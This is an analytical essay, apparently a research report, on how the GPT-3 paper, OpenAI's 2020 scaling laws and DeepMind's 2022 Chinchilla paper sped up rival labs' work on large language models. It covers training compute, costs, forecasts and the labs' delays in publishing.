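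The rivals' token counts look copied from GPT-3. DeepMind probably had enough text to use more, since it later trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. The advice to favor model size over text may have affected how rivals used additional compute. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Applied to GPT-3's proportions, the formula would have given a model about twice as large, trained on 30% more text. Microsoft and NVIDIA tripled the size and used 10% less text, so they favored size over text even more than the formula recommended.

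This pattern fits equally well with developers who had absorbed the general message that size matters most and with those who wanted to announce the largest model in the world. Gundlach and colleagues assume in their calculation that developers followed the 2020 advice, but they caution that outsiders don't know which recipe was used for many models. Their calculation is therefore not evidence of what caused the pattern.

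In the January paper, Kaplan and colleagues also warned that their laws must eventually contradict each other, because the law for compute would predict a lower loss than the law for text allows, given how little text the training would use. They expected the formulas to fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low. Training Megatron-Turing NLG took about 9,900 petaflop/s-days, close to where they expected the formulas to fail.

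The mistake wasted more compute on the later models than on GPT-3, where it wasted five months' worth. By DeepMind's 2022 formula, a developer using the best split could have matched Gopher with a quarter of its compute and Megatron-Turing NLG with about a sixth. On the same basis, those savings are worth roughly seven and nine months. These figures are upper limits on the slowdown, because they measure the models against a rule nobody had yet published. Without OpenAI's papers, rivals might have kept training smaller models for longer, as they had before, which would have wasted less compute in some cases and more in others. OpenAI made the same mistake with GPT-3, so its rivals' lost time didn't necessarily widen its lead.

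A published answer can also discourage people from repeating the measurement. Any large laboratory could have run a similar study, since the largest standard run in OpenAI's took less than half a percent of GPT-3's compute. Even so, 26 months passed before DeepMind published the correction. Without the January paper, somebody might have asked the question afresh and got a better answer sooner.

The January paper by itself saved rivals such as Google and DeepMind perhaps zero to three months. Both were already building larger models, the MIT group had published a similar law, and the six-month estimate for rediscovery covers GPT-3 as well as the formulas. The paper may have slowed down a developer that took its advice as a reason to put all its extra compute into model size. The October paper probably saved developers of language models no time.

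## The GPT-3 paper, May 2020

OpenAI's formulas predicted how far a larger model's loss would fall, but not whether the model would be worth its cost. GPT-3 was the first convincing evidence that it could be. OpenAI published the paper on 28 May 2020 and in June opened a test version of a commercial service based on the model. Over the next two years, about ten organisations trained comparable models. Cottier, who studied these projects in 2022, estimates that GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. His estimate is based on a few trend lines and comments from three researchers, and it includes the effects of OpenAI's product and the publicity as well as the paper.

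### What GPT-3 demonstrated

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it with over 100 times as much compute and about 50 times as much text. One prompt in the paper contains an instruction to translate English to French, the example "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and then the word "cheese", which the model should follow with "fromage". Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to translate, but about 7% of its training text was in languages other than English.

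The same model correctly answered 83% of a set of common-sense questions about the physical world, more than any earlier model. It also wrote news articles that readers generally couldn't tell from real ones. On reading comprehension tests it scored between 36% and 85%, usually below models trained for the purpose. A company could now imagine selling one model for many tasks instead of building one for each.

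Rivals that already trained Transformers learned mainly that a model this large was worth building. Researchers disagree about how surprising this was. Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, an independent group that set out to copy GPT-3. He told Toby Shevlane, who interviewed AI researchers about how laboratories release their models, that people had considered scaling "a very silly thing to do" until OpenAI changed their minds. Leahy thinks faster progress is dangerous and was criticizing OpenAI, so he probably exaggerated. NVIDIA and Microsoft had both published very large models before GPT-3, and Google had trained its chatbot Meena with a third as much compute as GPT-3.

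A researcher who had trained language models at an AI safety laboratory gave Cottier a more moderate account, saying that other groups were training larger models every few months and getting better results, but not everyone realised that size was the main reason. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who worked with models such as BERT, didn't think GPT-3 had surprised specialists and called it "impressive from an engineering point of view". These accounts are compatible if the specialists expected larger models to work and the managers who controlled the budgets did not.

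### Who built comparable models

By September 2022 Cottier had found 13 models that met his definition of GPT-3-like. The table lists the main ones after GPT-3, with his estimates of when the developers finished training them and how good they were.

| Model | Developer | Parameters, billions | Training finished | Months after GPT-3 paper | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
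| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | May 2021 | 12 | Possibly as good, in Korean |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 | July 2021 | 14 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | July 2021 | 14 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 260 | September 2021 | 16 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | November 2021 | 18 | Much better |
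| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | January 2022 | 20 | Similar, but disputed |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners | 176 | July 2022 | 26 | Similar |

DeepMind was the first rival to train a comparable model, Gopher, seven months after the paper, but didn't announce it until December 2021. The public first heard of a comparable model when Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a year after GPT-3. Google's 18-month lag depends partly on which model is counted. PaLM was its first model to surpass GPT-3, but before September 2021 Google had already trained LaMDA-PT, which had 137 billion parameters and was probably somewhat worse than GPT-3.

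In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta published OPT-175B and became the first developer to report success in an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3. Cottier later doubted that OPT-175B counts as a successful replication, and admitted that he had missed important evidence while revising his study. He rejected the explanation that OPT-175B looked worse only because critics compared it with the improved GPT-3 of 2022 instead of the original, since Meta's own tests followed the prompts in the 2020 paper. If OPT-175B doesn't count, nobody had closely copied GPT-3 after 23 months, though several developers had built better models.

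The dates suggest that most of these projects began after May 2020, because a company already working on such a model by then would probably have finished well before May 2021. A rival might instead have had a similar model almost ready and held it back to avoid looking like an imitator. Cottier thinks this is less than 50% likely, because the rival would probably have published an improved version within six months, and nobody did. But DeepMind kept Gopher unpublished for a year, which weakens his argument.

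All the developers were companies that worked on AI and had more than $10 million in capital, or collaborations that included one. French state agencies gave BLOOM about $3.4 million worth of computing time, and academics and independent researchers contributed to it. Cottier is 85% confident that no university, government laboratory or independent group had publicly built such a model alone. GPT-2 had been much easier to copy. Shevlane estimates that anyone could download an equivalent four to seven months after GPT-2 was announced, and training one cost $25,000 to $50,000.

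A simple cost model shows why so few organisations could copy GPT-3. Cottier multiplies the price of renting the chips by three corrections:

total cost = rental price × experiments × discount / utilisation.

The rental price is what the final training run would cost on chips working at full theoretical speed. "Experiments" is the project's total compute divided by the compute for the final run. The discount is the fraction of the rental price the developer actually pays, and utilisation is the fraction of the chips' full speed the developer achieves. GPT-3's training run took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, so its rental price is about $820,000 at 2022 prices for NVIDIA's A100 chip.

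A leading laboratory might use twice the compute of the final run, achieve half the theoretical speed, and own its chips, which Cottier treats as paying 30% of the rental price. Its cost would be $820,000 × 2 × 0.3 / 0.5, or about $980,000. A less experienced team might use five times the compute of the final run, achieve 30% of the theoretical speed, and pay 63% of the rental price, which would cost $820,000 × 5 × 0.63 / 0.3, or about $8.6 million. After allowing for uncertainty, Cottier concludes that a leading laboratory could have copied GPT-3 by May 2022 for about $2 million, while four people with two years of combined experience would have needed about $10 million.

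The cost of training had also fallen since 2020. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final run cost OpenAI $12 million, with an interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that Meta's run cost $1.7 million. Most of the sevenfold reduction came from better chips. A developer that could afford $2 million but not $12 million had to wait for those chips, no matter how early it read the paper.

### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters

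EleutherAI's founders wanted to copy GPT-3 and release the result to everyone. The group first used a Google programme that gives researchers free access to its chips, but this provided too little compute. CoreWeave, which was starting a cloud computing business, then let the group use its graphics processors for free. In exchange, CoreWeave got its hardware tested and learned what customers would need to train large models. In January 2022 EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters. Cottier estimates that training it took 9.3 × 10²² operations, less than a third of GPT-3's total.

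Cottier attributes the shortfall to a lack of processors, caused by CoreWeave's limited budget and a worldwide chip shortage. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, first told him that the group could probably have copied GPT-3 with more processors. After reading a draft of Cottier's study, Black put the chance that the group had the necessary skills at 40 to 50%. Cottier thought even this was too high, since the group never had to deal with the problems that arise in training a model nine times as large.

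But Cottier's estimates vary widely. In one place he puts the group's chance of succeeding by February 2022 with enough compute at more than 20%, and in another he is 65% confident that it could have. Stella Biderman, who contributed the most after Black, said the group didn't have enough compute for proper testing and "probably got a bit lucky" that the 20-billion-parameter run worked. The group did lack compute, but nobody can tell whether inexperience would have stopped it anyway.

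GPT-3 clearly changed what EleutherAI tried to do, but by early 2022 the group had not trained a model as good as GPT-3. DeepMind published Chinchilla's rule two months after EleutherAI finished training GPT-NeoX-20B. By that rule, the compute used for GPT-NeoX-20B was almost enough to train a model as good as GPT-3.

### When somebody else would have published an equivalent

To estimate how far ahead of its time GPT-3 was, Cottier made three forecasts of when an equivalent model would have appeared, as an expert might have done just before May 2020. For the first, he extended training compute trends from a public database of AI models until they reached GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations. The result depends heavily on which models one includes.

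| Models in the trend | Date it reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years only | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, whole deep learning era | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Exceptionally large models only | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |
| All AI models, recent years only | 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |

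The weighted average is 25 months. The trend in the last row has a weight of only 0.1 but contributes 7.5 of those months. Cottier left it out when he calculated the forecast's margin of error, but kept it in the average. Without it, the average is 19 months.

These trends describe typical models, but GPT-3's equivalent would have been one of the most expensive of its time, so Cottier's second forecast allowed for models well above the trend. Language models with ten times as much compute as the trend line were fairly common. Meena, for example, used 1.1 × 10²³ operations in January 2020, when the line was at about 10²². Cottier therefore estimated when the line would reach 3 × 10²², a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, two months after the paper.

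The third forecast is 12 months, from the researcher at the AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards large models "about a year earlier than they otherwise would have". Cottier gave the three forecasts weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the overall figure is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

He rounds this to 11 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17. The interval excludes the two-month forecast, although he considers that forecast the closest to what he wants to know and gives it half the weight. He says the interval should probably be wider. Equal weights would raise the estimate to 13 months, and dropping the 75-month trend from the first forecast would instead lower it to 9.

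Meena is evidence for a short delay. At the growth rate in the first row of the table, 6.3-fold a year, Google would have reached GPT-3's compute seven months after Meena, by the end of August 2020. But a model with that much compute would not automatically have had the same effect as GPT-3. Google built Meena for conversation, and somebody would have had to try a larger model on dozens of unrelated tasks before competitors saw a reason to copy it.

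No rival is known to have trained an equivalent of GPT-3 by July 2020, or for several months after that, even though everyone could see that GPT-3 had worked. This counts against the two-month forecast. The trend data may have made equivalent models look closer than they were, because a developer that has once spent ten times the usual amount doesn't necessarily keep doing so.

### From eleven months to six

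The 11-month figure is an estimate of when anybody would have published an equivalent, whereas the speed-up compares two dates for the same rival. Cottier therefore used the figure as a starting point and adjusted it based on what researchers told him. He lowered it to six months because Turc didn't find GPT-3 very surprising and because the compute trends don't fully reflect the growing interest in language models since GPT-1 and BERT in 2018. He widened the interval to 1–18 months because he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans in early 2020.

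Irving is the best witness on DeepMind, because he is the last author named on the Gopher paper. He said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", which implies some speed-up, but he didn't say how large it was or whether the push came from the paper, the later publicity or earlier inside knowledge of GPT-3. Turc told Cottier that "somebody else would have inevitably reached the same scale" and that Google had the resources before OpenAI reached it, but couldn't say whether Google would have made it a priority.

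The third witness is the researcher at the AI safety laboratory. Cottier had already used this researcher's remark as one of the three forecasts, so counting it again as testimony gives one offhand comment a lot of influence. None of the three witnesses described a written plan or budget from before May 2020, and such a document would be better evidence than all their recollections together.

The forecasts provide a rough check on the six-month estimate for DeepMind. Cottier guesses that OpenAI needed about three months to evaluate GPT-3 and write the paper. If DeepMind had needed as long, and had been the rival that published on each forecast date, it would have finished training in month 22, in month 9, or just before GPT-3's publication. It actually finished training Gopher in month 7, so the speed-ups are 15 months, two months, and a negative number that is counted as zero. With Cottier's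 weights, the average is about five months. It is about ten if one drops the two-month forecast, which gives the zero, because no equivalent had appeared by then.

Six months is therefore plausible for DeepMind, though this check uses the same uncertain forecasts. But Cottier also uses six months for the time any other developer would have needed to build a model as capable as GPT-3 if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws. The first known rival took seven months with those publications available, so this would mean that publishing them slowed rivals down, which Cottier doesn't believe. The figure makes sense only as a speed-up, meaning that without the publications DeepMind would have finished its model in about June 2021 instead of December 2020.

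Google is harder to assess because it reacted more slowly. Cottier attributes this to a relative lack of interest in larger language models, since Google had the means to build them. Uszkoreit later said that Google could have had such a model in 2019 or 2020, which fits that explanation. A company in this position can gain a lot from a demonstration, but only if its managers pay attention, and Google still took 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

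### The plain paper and the public product

OpenAI tried to keep the paper from attracting attention. A senior staff member told Shevlane that the company had decided the responsible course was to publish a "really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis from many fields. The paper discusses the model's weaknesses at length and doesn't feature samples of GPT-3's writing prominently. OpenAI had introduced GPT-2 with a blog post, but it published none for GPT-3, and the authors announced the paper on Twitter.

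Google searches for "GPT-3" were low at first, staying at 1 to 2% of their late-July peak from 28 May to 11 July 2020. During that time, OpenAI opened the test version of its service, which let outside programmers send text to GPT-3 over the internet and receive its output. Searches then rose to 36% of their peak, and reached the peak in the week of 19 to 25 July, nearly two months after the paper.

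Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets mentioning GPT-3 that were posted between 12 and 22 July. The rate rose from almost none to about 900 every three hours, not counting retweets. In the most popular tweets, early users showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. Far more people could understand these demonstrations than the test scores in the GPT-3 paper.

The service grew out of a tool for OpenAI's own staff. In about January 2020, some researchers wanted more of their colleagues to try the company's largest models, because they learned more about a model when more people used it. Others then saw that the tool might sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the staff member told Shevlane that this gave the company some incentive to show that it could make money. The researchers' wish to avoid attention therefore conflicted with the need to find customers for the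 product.

Search figures measure the general public's interest, whereas DeepMind's researchers could have read the paper in May without hearing about it on Twitter. The publicity probably mattered more to executives, investors and companies outside the few leading laboratories. Cottier ranks publicity first among the accelerating factors, but could not determine whether it influenced the decisions of any particular large developer.

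How much the paper itself sped up rivals depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. Suppose it had withheld the paper but opened the service on the same date. Rivals would have known by late July that OpenAI had a remarkable model, so one that needed only that proof would have lost about two months. But users of the service couldn't see how OpenAI had built the model. Competitors would have had to guess its size, and some might have looked for a secret method instead of enlarging their own Transformers. The paper showed that there was no such method, because the design was almost the same as GPT-2's. It also disclosed settings that made the model easier to copy.

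Cottier's six-month estimate most closely fits the case where OpenAI withheld both the paper and the service. He doesn't separate the effects of the paper, the publicity and inside knowledge, so the paper alone probably sped up Google and DeepMind by less than six months.

### Responses in China and South Korea

Interest in GPT-3 spread quickly in East Asia. In 2020 China had the highest share of Google searches for "GPT-3" of any country. South Korea came second, with 34% of China's share, and the United States ranked seventeenth, with 11%. The Chinese figure is unreliable because few people in China use Google, and those who do probably follow foreign technology more closely than most.

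According to Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, a group from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a much smaller model of the same type, the Chinese Pretrained Language Model, about six months after GPT-3. It had 2.6 billion parameters, one sixty-seventh as many as GPT-3, and the group trained it on 100 gigabytes of Chinese text. GPT-3's training text was mostly English, so a Chinese model had its own market even if it was less capable.

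Huawei then built the 207-billion-parameter model PanGu-α with partners including Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Chinese government sponsors. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was almost certainly worse, because the developers trained the largest version on only about 40 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that training took about 5 × 10²² operations (6 × 207 billion parameters × 40 billion tokens), a sixth of GPT-3's total. Cottier suspects that the developers ran out of time or money, or met a technical problem that they couldn't solve before a deadline.

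Chinese companies reached GPT-3's level of compute about a year after the paper. Inspur used 4,095 petaflop/s-days to train Yuan 1.0, about 12% more than GPT-3 took. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan with computing support from Peng Cheng Laboratory. Baidu had published power laws for language models in 2017, so it knew more than two years before the GPT-3 paper that larger models improve predictably. But it built a model of GPT-3's size only after OpenAI had shown what such a model could do.

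In South Korea, Naver said it had brought in supercomputers in October 2020, five months after the paper, and it announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. If Naver bought the machines because of GPT-3, the paper and the publicity led it to get computing power sooner, as well as to decide sooner. If it had already ordered them for other work, it could start sooner and would have gained less from an early decision to buy. The order date would show which happened, but Naver's announcement doesn't include it.

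How close HyperCLOVA came to GPT-3 is also uncertain. One public database lists its training compute as 5.4 × 10²² operations. Applying the formula to the 204 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens that Naver announced gives 6.9 × 10²³, more than twice GPT-3's compute. Cottier prefers about 5 × 10²³, but he is only 50% confident that the model was at least as powerful as GPT-3. Last Week in AI lists HyperCLOVA and Jurassic-1 together with the Chinese models as groups "working towards their own versions of GPT-3". That reasonably describes their purpose, but it doesn't show how soon any of them would have started without OpenAI's example.

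### How long OpenAI and DeepMind waited to publish

The staff member who described the dull paper to Shevlane said that GPT-3 had existed "for a long time" before the paper came out, and that OpenAI delayed publication partly because it was concerned about speeding up the arrival of more general AI. The delay was a matter of months, which in this person's view "doesn't really count". The wait was also stressful, because another laboratory might have published first.

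Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared. He allows three months for evaluation and writing and counts the other four as deliberate delay. He has little confidence in this figure, and the October date is the weakest part of it. Shevlane wrote in February 2022 that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 around two years earlier, which would put it in early 2020. If OpenAI finished in January 2020, allowing the same three months leaves a deliberate delay of only one month.

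DeepMind waited longer to publish Gopher, and the dates are better documented. It trained the model for 920 hours in November and December 2020 and published the paper a year later. Cottier estimates that it could have published nine months sooner. Irving told him that DeepMind withheld the code and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm without more safety work. Cottier assumes that the paper was delayed for the same reason, but he has no direct evidence. Google may also have delayed its PaLM paper by a couple of months, according to an offhand remark by someone at an industry AI lab.

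Delaying publication reduces the speed-up for any rival that already has the compute. If GPT-3 gave such a rival six months and OpenAI had published four months sooner, the rival would have gained up to ten months. So if the total speed-up is this small, the staff member's remark that a few months don't count seems wrong. The delay would have mattered less to a company that was waiting for cheaper chips.

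DeepMind's secrecy also affects the estimate of what would have happened without GPT-3. If DeepMind had finished a comparable model in June 2021, six months later than it did, and had again waited a year to publish, Naver and AI21 Labs would not have learned of the model until June 2022. Google, which shares a parent company with DeepMind, might have heard sooner. A rediscovered result helps other companies only once they learn of it, so independent companies could have gained much more from GPT-3 than DeepMind did.

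### The likely speed-up

Cottier's six months is a reasonable central estimate of how much the paper, the service and the publicity together sped up Google and DeepMind, though a range of 2 to 12 months fits the evidence better. A speedup of less than two months is hard to reconcile with Irving's organisational push and with seven months in which no rival finished a comparable model. More than a year is unlikely for DeepMind, which had already started, but possible for Google, which had the chips and showed little interest.

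The speed-up was probably larger for companies that had the money but no such project, such as Naver and AI21 Labs. AI21 had reportedly raised $34.5 million before it announced a model that cost several million dollars to train, and its investors probably would not have accepted that expense without GPT-3 as an example. Such companies would have had to wait for another public demonstration. Microsoft, Google or DeepMind might have provided one within six months, or they might have kept their models private for much longer, so a speed-up of 6 to 18 months is plausible.

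The GPT-3 paper did much less to help universities and independent groups build a model as good as GPT-3 by 2022, because most of them could not pay for the compute. They could still experiment with GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, and the paper gave them a target for models they could afford.

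## The Chinchilla paper, March 2022

After GPT-3, developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that these models were too large for their compute budgets and had been trained on too little text. Correcting this required only existing technology and a careful measurement that any large developer could have afforded. The paper probably sped up a large developer by two to six months, and it came too late to change models already in training.

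### Three ways to measure the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate which combination of parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

The researchers began by training models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each four times, with training lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size. Next they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one. At each budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest loss, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones ran out of compute before they had seen enough text. Last, they fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs.

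| Method | Parameters grow as compute to the power | Tokens grow as compute to the power | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each level of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Valleys at nine fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| One formula for all runs | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| OpenAI's 2020 advice | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 730 billion |

With both powers at 0.50, a developer with a hundred times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget measurement on another collection of web text and on computer code, and found powers for parameters of 0.50 and 0.53. It also compared its rule with OpenAI's by training a model of the size each recommended for 10²¹ operations, which was about 2.8 billion parameters under DeepMind's rule and about 4.7 billion under OpenAI's. The smaller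 model finished with the lower loss.

### Deriving the rule

The fitted formula shows where the rule comes from:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the unavoidable loss, the middle term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the last term is the penalty for seeing only D tokens. With compute C fixed at 6ND, the number of tokens is C / 6N, so the loss depends on N alone:

loss = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β.

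A larger N shrinks the size penalty but raises the text penalty. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, and setting the derivative to zero gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β.

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as the resulting 1% cut in text raises it. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C / 6)^(β / (α + β)) and D = (1 / G) × (C / 6)^(α / (α + β)),

where G = (αA / βB)^(1 / (α + β)). If α equals β, both powers are exactly one half and the two quantities grow in equal proportion. The rule is therefore a consequence of size and text having nearly the same exponent.

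Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a formula of this form in September 2019. Anyone who read their paper could have added the compute constraint and carried out these steps, but nobody had published constants measured on large Transformers.

### The mistake in DeepMind's own fit

The formula gave 40 billion parameters as the best size for Gopher's compute budget, well below the other two estimates. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues explained why in *Chinchilla Scaling*, after recovering 240 of DeepMind's data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitting the formula.

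DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them. The result was so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants, which also explains the implausibly narrow error margins. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. DeepMind had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

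The new fit has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, so parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.51. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published constants imply about 70. For Gopher's budget it gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla, so the correction strengthens the rule. A rival that had trusted the published constants would have lost little, because loss changes slowly with model size near the optimum. By the new fit, a 40-billion-parameter model with Gopher's budget wastes only about a tenth of its compute.

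However, the new fit reduces the estimated savings. With the corrected constants, matching the older models takes about 60% of GPT-3's compute rather than a third, half of Gopher's rather than a quarter, and a third of Megatron-Turing NLG's rather than a sixth. These estimates are also extrapolated from much smaller models, but they suggest that rivals had wasted less compute than the original paper implied.

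### Gopher and Chinchilla compared

The table compares the two models, with penalties calculated from the corrected constants. RACE-h tests reading comprehension with questions from exams for Chinese high-school students, BIG-bench is a varied set of 62 tasks, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
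| Compute by the 6ND formula | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| PIQA | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little text. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss a little, but its additional text lowers it by nearly twice as much. The predicted difference in loss between the two models is only about 0.03, yet their scores differ by seven to eleven points on four of the five tests. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and on 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks.

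The comparison is imperfect. DeepMind counts the two budgets as equal, but the simple formula gives Chinchilla 17% more compute. DeepMind also used a better optimizer for Chinchilla and stored its parameters at higher precision, and both changes helped in tests on smaller models. Part of the gain therefore didn't come from the rule. Chinchilla's larger training set was also more likely to contain test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to its results in plain text prediction.

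In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. At that pace, the 7.6-point gain from Gopher to Chinchilla would take 14 months. But Gopher beat the June 2022 forecast six months early, so the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and 14 months overstates how much time the rule saved.

### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

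OpenAI and DeepMind had both trained Transformers on web text and compared their losses. Nobody fully explained their different answers until 2024.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI leaving out the embedding parameters and the compute that goes with them. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings add only about 5% to a model with a billion other parameters, but they double the size of a model with ten million. Leaving them out greatly understates the compute needed to train the smallest models, so the best model size for a small amount of compute looks smaller than it is. The error shrinks as compute grows, so the best size seems to rise faster than it does. To check this, Pearce and Song trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave a power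 of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's procedure with models of up to 901 million parameters, then corrected it step by step. OpenAI had measured a power of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for inefficient batch sizes.

| Procedure | Best size grows as compute to the power |
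|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 procedure | 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune learning rate, batch size and optimizer for each size instead | 0.52 |

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best full training run for the smallest ones. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past it. In the reproduction, the best number of tokens per parameter ranged from 5 to 2,617 depending on the budget. After all the corrections, it stayed between 11 and 22.

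DeepMind had blamed the learning-rate schedule, which accounts for only 0.03 of the difference. It had found the right rule without finding the main reasons the old one was wrong. A rival wouldn't have needed to find those reasons either, as long as it repeated the measurement carefully. But OpenAI's October 2020 paper had seemed to confirm the old advice for images, video and mathematics. Porian and colleagues point out that this paper counted compute in the same way and also used a long warm-up. To readers in 2021, the results seemed to agree across several media, but they partly shared the same mistakes.

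### Rivals' models before and after the paper

Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, 11 months after the Chinchilla paper, is the clearest dated case of a rival using the rule. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) write in *LLaMA* that the Chinchilla scaling laws inspired their approach. The table shows how far Meta departed from the usual earlier proportions.

| Model | Developer | Trained or published | Parameters, billions | Tokens, billions | Tokens per parameter |
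|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | July 2021 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| LaMDA | Google | By September 2021 | 137 | 768 | 5.6 |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | 540 | 768 | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |
| LLaMA, largest | Meta | February 2023 | 65 | 1,400 | 21 |
| LLaMA, smallest | Meta | February 2023 | 6.7 | 1,000 | 149 |

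LaMDA's figure of 768 billion tokens comes from the conference version of the Chinchilla paper, in which Hoffmann and colleagues corrected their original figure of 168 billion. LaMDA therefore doesn't fit their claim that developers had settled on about 300 billion tokens.

Meta is the best comparison because it trained large models shortly before and after the paper. In January 2022 it finished OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3. Its largest LLaMA model, trained after the paper, had just over a third as many parameters and almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters. Touvron and colleagues report that this model beat Chinchilla on most common-sense tests but scored a few points lower on MMLU. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor.

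Training was a small part of the 11 months, since the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 processors. The training text includes Wikipedia pages from June to August 2022, so Meta was still collecting data well after DeepMind published. Under the rule, developers need more text, so a rival with enough compute in March 2022 may still have had to wait for its data.

Google announced PaLM 2 in May 2023, 14 months after the paper. Google lists compute-optimal scaling as one of three research advances behind the model, and *Chinchilla Scaling* notes that the developers repeated the measurement and also found that model size and training data should grow roughly equally. This shows that Google took the rule seriously enough to check it, but it is weaker evidence of the effect of publication, because Google might have learned the result from its sister company without a public paper.

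### Models already in training

The paper came too late to influence PaLM, which Google had finished training about four months earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues treat PaLM as concurrent work and estimate that it used about five times Chinchilla's compute. By the corrected formula, the best model for PaLM's compute would have had about 150 billion parameters and been trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. Google could have matched PaLM with a little under 60% of the compute.

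BLOOM, the open model from Hugging Face and its partners, kept GPT-3's size although its training ended in July 2022, four months after the Chinchilla paper. Its developers had probably fixed the size by March. A developer that learns during training that its model is too large can't shrink it without starting again, but a smaller model can be trained further on more text. Google did this with a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, raising its score on a programming test from 15.9% to 23.7%, close to the full-sized model's 26.2%. Touvron and colleagues list both versions, but their labels and scores don't show whether the Chinchilla paper was the reason for the extra training.

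### Whether rivals had found the rule privately

Companies rarely publish dated experiment logs, so the sizes of their models are the main evidence of whether they had already privately corrected the 2020 advice.

The evidence is strongest for Google, which probably hadn't worked out the Chinchilla rule when it planned PaLM in 2021. PaLM was its most expensive language model at the time, yet it had a quarter as many training tokens per parameter as LaMDA. Google is unlikely to have lowered the ratio so much if it knew the rule, unless it wanted a very large model for other reasons.

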